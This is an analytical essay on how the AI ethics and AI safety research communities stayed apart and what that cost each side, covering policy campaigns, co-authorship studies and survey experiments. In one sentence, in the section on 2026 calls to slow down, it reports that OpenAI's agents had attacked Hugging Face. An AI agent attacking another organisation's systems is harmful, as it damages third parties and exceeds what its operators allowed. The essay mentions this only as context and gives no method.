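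European law came closer to combining the two groups' demands. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a policy brief, which Gebru signed, urging the European Union not to exclude general-purpose models from its AI Act. The Future of Life Institute had been asking for the same thing. The two institutes campaigned separately and gave different reasons. The Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and record the energy they used. Developers whose training runs exceed 10²⁵ operations must also test for serious dangers and report incidents. The Act contains most of the invented rule, but not the power to refuse permission before training starts, and companies have continued to train larger models.

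The two groups also both opposed a proposed federal ban on state AI laws in 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing such laws for ten years. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified against the ban in Congress. The Future of Life Institute, Encode and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, opposed it too. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and many musicians also objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

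That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the ban's main promoter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost the support he needed. Still, the campaign worked without a shared view of AI. A governor could defend a law on deepfakes, an ethics researcher a law on discrimination, and a safety researcher a future law on dangerous models. Grace had argued that people outside the safety community could do what its members found awkward, and here many of them did. But blocking a ban is easier than imposing a limit on AI, because each ally can keep its own laws without anyone having to choose between them. The victory was also incomplete, since in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

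The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released that October (its website gives a date in September), was far more ambitious. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along with Prince Harry, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The number of signatures later reached 134,015. The best-known ethics critics were not among the names the organisers promoted, and someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy has little reason to ask for a ban on it. No government has adopted the ban.

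In March 2026 the institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which warns of companies replacing people in more and more roles and of power concentrating "in unaccountable institutions". Much of its summary resembles the critics' 2023 reply, except for its enthusiasm for trustworthy AI. The similarity suggests that at least one safety organisation had learned to argue in the critics' terms.

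The most prominent calls to slow down in 2026 came from the companies. In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed putting independent evaluators inside laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Musk endorsed the essay and Altman agreed with it, promising to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is not legally enforceable. These calls are a poor test of an alliance between ethics and safety researchers, because the people making them already controlled the models. The calls also came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which gave the companies a reason to worry that they had not gotten from any open letter.

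### Whether an alliance could have slowed scaling in 2021

Google had already ignored a protest by thousands of people, many of them its own employees, and went on to fire Mitchell and train PaLM. A few hundred more signatures from safety researchers would have made little difference.

Safety researchers might have had more influence as employees, since companies wanted their skills and could not easily replace them. But when Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, OpenAI kept making its models larger. A joint refusal to work by the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind would have been a stronger threat, but it would also have required the greatest sacrifice from them.

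If an alliance had persuaded the leading company to stop, it would have delayed the field by about the length of that company's lead, which some participants in the GPT-3 workshop estimated at only six to nine months. During 2021, Huawei, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and Microsoft together with Nvidia all announced language models larger than GPT-3. To delay the field for longer, an alliance would have had to stop most of these developers, in at least three countries.

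Critics had a better chance of delaying the release of products than the training of models. Google had built the chatbot LaMDA by 2021 but did not release it to the public. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean told staff in December 2022 that a wrong answer would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's, so the company was moving more cautiously. Public criticism may have contributed to Google's caution, but competition soon overcame that caution. ChatGPT had come out two weeks before Dean's remarks, and Google announced a rival in February 2023.

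Legislation was the most promising route, though a slow one. The European Commission published its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, two months after Google fired Mitchell, and the draft did not specifically address general-purpose models. If both groups had pressed for rules on those models then, they might have got duties on data and testing added to the text sooner. The EU still needed three years to adopt the Act and another year to apply those duties, by which time GPT-4 was more than two years old. An alliance in 2021 probably could not have stopped scaling, but it might have brought some rules forward and made them stricter.

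The later campaigns are an uncertain guide to how an earlier alliance would have gone. ChatGPT made politicians and voters care more about language models than they had in 2021, so a joint campaign that year would have had a smaller audience, but it would also have faced companies with less money committed to the technology. By 2023 the groups had insulted each other in public, FTX had collapsed, and the critics had a theory about longtermism that made them suspect the institute's motives. Their answer to Tegmark therefore cannot show how Gebru would have responded to a call from OpenAI's or DeepMind's safety team in December 2020.

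## What the separation cost each side

By 2023, when campaigners first tried to form alliances, researchers in the two fields already worked mostly with people in their own field. Two recent studies measure this separation by tracking who writes with whom and who discusses whom, but neither can show what anyone lost because of it.

### Who writes with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched them for 114 terms typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "predictive policing". They then used a language model to remove papers that used one of these terms but were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

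Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list, and scored each author from all of that author's papers. They then linked each pair of co-authors, excluding anyone with only one paper. About 83 percent of the links joined two people in the same field. Based on the published figures, about half would have done so if researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, so the preference for people in the same field looks strong.

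Part of this result, however, comes from the method. A joint paper counts towards each co-author's score, so writing together makes two people look more alike. If an alignment researcher has written two papers, one of them on fairness with a fairness researcher, the joint paper alone moves the alignment researcher about halfway to the ethics side. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but shuffling also destroys this effect, so the comparison cannot be used to measure it. They also found that 51 percent of the authors in the network had used terms from both lists. Some of those authors may only have written about transparency, which is on both lists.

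The study claims that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but its detailed results are about authors, not papers. Among safety and ethics researchers who had never worked together, about 88 percent of the shortest co-author chains joining them passed through the 5 percent of authors with the most connections. The figure was 86 percent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. A few prolific people therefore link the whole network, and they would link almost any two groups within it.

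Ethics researchers are also loosely connected to each other through co-authorship. A chain of five or fewer co-authorship links joined 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9 percent of pairs with one person from each field, and 15 percent of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be linked this closely to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

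Specialisation alone would produce some of this distance. Heart surgeons write mostly with other heart surgeons, for example, without being in conflict with kidney specialists. Measuring other neighbouring fields in the same way, such as computer vision and language processing, would show how much of the gap is unusual. Training matters too. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers, interviewed 17 of them, and found that those with technical backgrounds collaborated across disciplines less often and tended to place less value on research with human subjects. Most participants came through a conference that tries to bring the two fields together, so the difference may well be larger elsewhere.

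Only about a third of the papers Roytburg and Miller studied date from 2020 to 2022, and their sample excludes preprints and forum posts, where safety researchers did much of their writing. Their figures therefore describe the divide in its later years better than they describe it at the time Google forced Gebru out.

### Who discusses whom

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines whether researchers in each field discuss the other. It uses 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, going back to 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so its 1,780 papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

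A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. "Engagement" measured how directly the paper addressed the other field's positions, and "integration" measured how far it combined the concerns of both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 3 and 4 as high, then sorted the papers into four groups by whether each score was high or low.

| Group | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
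|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | About 96% | About 95% |
| Coexistence | Low | High | 24 | 48 |
| Bridging | High | High | 21 | 38 |
| Confrontation | High | Low | 26 | 6 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged, and the other 163 fell into three groups of 72, 59 and 32. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores don't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper about detecting faulty sensor readings has no particular reason to mention racial bias, yet it is grouped with papers that avoid the subject on purpose. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

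The counts for the small groups are also less certain than they look. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, and their initial agreement with the model was only moderate, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. Their check covered only 100 of the more than 3,300 disengaged papers. If the model had misplaced just 5 percent of the disengaged papers, the other three groups would together contain about twice as many papers as reported.

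Ethics researchers were more than four times as likely as safety researchers to write a confrontational paper, which fits the earlier testimony about public hostility. But 26 such papers in more than seven years is not many, and most ethics researchers evidently wrote about other subjects.

The overlap between the two fields' problems is more convincing evidence of a cost. Researchers in both try to learn what people value, explain why a model made a decision and work out what a benchmark can prove. Yet none of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers reinvent each other's methods or miss problems that need knowledge from both fields.

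"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models", a 2021 DeepMind paper that people from both fields wrote together, noted that methods for making models less toxic could bias them against marginalised groups. A developer who measured only toxicity would have counted a model changed in this way as an improvement.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Many ethics critics thought they were losing something more valuable than co-authors. In 2023 Hanna and Bender complained in Scientific American that companies used talk of existential risk to misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* offered a mechanism for such a distraction. People and institutions have limited attention, and they take cues from one another about where to direct it. (Its main worry was that AI would draw attention away from climate change, nuclear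 war and pandemics.)

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes the public less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, on AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, and the fourth read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

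In February people then rated what AI was capable of causing. In May they rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in June they rated all three. The table gives the effect of the headlines about threats to humanity. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they corrected for the fact that some would seem true by luck. "Unclear" marks a result that could easily be chance after the correction.

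| What people rated | First measurement | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, unclear |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, unclear |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, unclear |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. Only one result favoured the critics, a fall of 0.42 points in May. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

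This is good evidence against the simple charge that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. It is weaker evidence on whether the two dangers compete for limited attention, because someone filling in a survey can rate both highly, whereas a newspaper editor or a legislator has to choose between them. People also read the headlines once, and nobody measured the effect of months of such coverage. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, went further, saying that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

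Late in 2023, someone who worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety side looked for evidence outside the laboratory that concern about extinction distracted people from the ethics critics' work. Interest in extinction had surged that spring after GPT-4, the pause letter and the statement on extinction. If it had crowded out the critics, they should have lost followers, searches or funding.

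The critics mostly had not lost attention or funding. Several well-known ones, including Bender, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the surge. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years, and in August 2023 it gave another $1.1 million over two years. Three months later, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

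The search data were mixed. The analysis covered searches for fourteen people, organisations and topics, and its author tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. Greater interest in extinction was associated with more searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software, but with fewer for copyright and slightly fewer for AI ethics. There was no clear effect on searches for the other ten. The method assumes that only general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which the author admitted was not true.

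All of this happened after ChatGPT had increased interest in nearly every question about AI, so the critics might have gained even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. The figures do rule out the worst version of the charge, that the critics' audience and funding collapsed in 2023.

### How priorities can narrow anyway

*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), an article in Science, noted that large AI companies said they were investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most general AI models. Lazar and Nelson argued that a narrowly technical agenda could not answer the main questions, and they called for a "sociotechnical" one that would study a system together with the people and institutions that use it.

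A minister can therefore fund one kind of research while voters worry about another, which the survey experiments could not detect. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 held four discussions of risk, three on subjects connected with catastrophe and one on threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and lost jobs. That division is sensible if those bodies do the work, but the summit is still the clearest example of an official agenda that favoured one side.

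American policy was broader. President Biden's executive order, signed two days before the summit, covered discrimination, privacy, fraud and jobs as well as the dangers of very powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". In a speech accompanying the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023) objected in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that the speech still anchored policymaking to "safe AI". The objection has some force, because a government that calls the whole subject safety may turn first to self-described safety researchers, even if the official definition includes discrimination.

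Some people tried to prevent this. Two weeks after the summit, Lazar helped run a workshop at Stanford that brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability. According to Stanford HAI (2024), he told them that setting goals such as "safety" required deep technical work and equally serious work on the social side.

### What the safety community lost

Safety researchers were late in trying to slow AI. Until the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was already out, many of them treated a slowdown as impossible. The ethics researchers had a counterexample from the same industry. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru showed that commercial software for classifying faces made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Other researchers and civil rights groups campaigned against police use of facial recognition, and in June 2020, during the protests over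 George Floyd's murder, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or suspended selling it to the police.

Those sales were a tiny part of the companies' revenue, so giving them up was much easier than giving up larger language models would have been. Still, a safety researcher who knew this campaign well would have had reason to think restraint might be possible. More contact with the campaigners might not have changed the field's strategy, since friendships with people at the companies would still have discouraged a campaign. The Future of Life Institute did not wait, and was already asking the European Union to regulate general-purpose AI in 2021.

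**Few allies in civil rights and labour.** Unions and civil rights groups were not prominent in the safety community's campaigns before 2023, though nobody seems to have counted its contacts with them. The 2023 Hollywood screenwriters' strike suggests what such allies could do. After nearly five months, the writers won a contract that stops studios from making them use AI. The pause letter had many famous signatories but won no enforceable limits. However, the writers could withhold work that the studios needed, and friendly relations alone would not have given safety researchers that leverage.

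Safety campaigners also had trouble finding arguments that moved people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action. The study tested alternatives on 1,063 people and recommends talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Ethics researchers and unions had been making arguments about work for years. The separation may have deprived safety campaigners of a few years of practice with such arguments, but the loss was not permanent, since an actors' union and a women's organisation supported California's safety bill in 2024.

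The separation may have led safety researchers to pay little attention to corporate retaliation. This is the most plausible of the three losses, because they later faced a similar problem. Kelsey Piper reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and the company said it would not enforce the agreements. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks without fear of retaliation.

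People on the ethics side had worked earlier on protecting employees who speak out. In 2021 Ifeoma Ozoma, who had accused Pinterest of racial discrimination, helped win a California law that stops employers from using secrecy agreements to hide harassment or discrimination at work. The law did not protect someone who wanted to report a dangerous model. California added that protection four years later, in the 2025 law that also made large developers publish their safety plans. It is only a guess that safety researchers could have won it sooner by taking up the issue when Google forced out Gebru and Mitchell. Few legislators in 2021 had heard of the danger those researchers would have wanted to report.

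### What the ethics critics lost

**Influence on rules for the most powerful models.** Before ChatGPT, the critics arguably had more influence in government than the safety researchers. In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, after Nelson had led the work on it. It set out protections against discrimination, among other things, but had no legal force. New York City had already passed a law in 2021 requiring bias audits of hiring software.

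The critics had less success with rules written for the largest models. California's 2024 bill and 2025 law dealt with catastrophic harm, not discrimination. This may be partly because ethics researchers wrote less about how to police such models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified 38 bridging papers from safety and 21 from ethics. Thirteen of the safety papers discussed public oversight, such as outside audits and incident reports, but only one of the ethics papers did. These numbers are small, and ethics researchers have written a great deal about audits elsewhere.

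Roytburg and Miller believe that the split has carried over into international policy. They write that the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, largely neglected bias and fairness. That is too harsh, since the January 2025 edition has a section on bias and others on privacy, jobs and the environment. Its writers included Deb Raji and Sayash Kapoor, who had both criticised the emphasis on extinction, and Emma Strubell, whose carbon emission estimates Bender and colleagues had used. European law also includes duties on training data and energy that the critics wanted. In some places the critics had less influence on frontier policy than the safety community did, but they clearly had some.

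**Credibility.** The Algorithmic Bridge claims that critics weakened their sound complaints about secrecy and irresponsibility by also claiming that the products were not much good. Once people could see that ChatGPT worked, they had an excuse to reject the whole argument. Lum feared the same thing. These are informed opinions, but nobody has published a survey tracking researchers' trust in the critics before and after ChatGPT. The critics' growing audience suggests any loss was mainly among people who used or built the models.

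It is also unclear whether the separation caused this loss. Bender had published her argument about meaning before Google forced Gebru out, and she has kept to it through years of public debate. More conversation with safety researchers might have persuaded other critics to put less weight on the models' weaknesses, though Lum changed her mind by using ChatGPT.

The loss of ethics teams inside companies is well documented. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in 2022. That November, soon after buying Twitter, Elon Musk dismissed most of the people who studied the ethics of its algorithms. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in early 2023, although it kept an office for responsible AI. All three companies were cutting thousands of other jobs or were about to, so it is hard to attribute these losses to anyone's views on extinction risk from AI.

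Support from safety researchers would probably not have saved the ethics teams, since safety researchers could not protect their own team at OpenAI. OpenAI announced a team on controlling superhuman AI in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. A joint campaign for the independence of all such teams would have served both groups, but the companies could still have refused.

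### What each side may have gained

The separation had some benefits too. Researchers who don't share assumptions are less likely to make the same mistake. If the fields had merged in 2020, a joint committee might have settled on whichever risks its largest funder preferred, or dropped the questions that caused arguments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour more cooperation on shared problems, accept that separate groups can pursue ideas that a forced compromise would weaken. They think confrontation can also help by making people explain whose evidence counts and who pays for the research.

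The ethics critics avoided the damage from FTX's collapse. The exchange's bankruptcy lawyers pursued money it had given away, and the main charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed to repay about $27 million. An ethics institute that had accepted Bankman-Fried's money as part of an alliance might have had to return it, and would have found it awkward to keep criticising the power of rich donors.

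Staying separate spared safety researchers some political trouble. In March 2024, Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* discussed what might happen if the term covered both catastrophe and bias. Mike Solana, a vice-president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Semafor that people who cared about diversity benefited from confusing the two. Someone who agreed with him might have dismissed a warning about dangerous models if it came from the same office as advice on the diversity of AI-generated pictures.

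Governments soon started to treat the subjects differently. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That July, the Trump administration called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guide to managing AI risk, while asking officials to keep testing powerful models for threats to national security. A single programme covering both fields might have lost all its support, or it might have had enough supporters to defend the work on bias.
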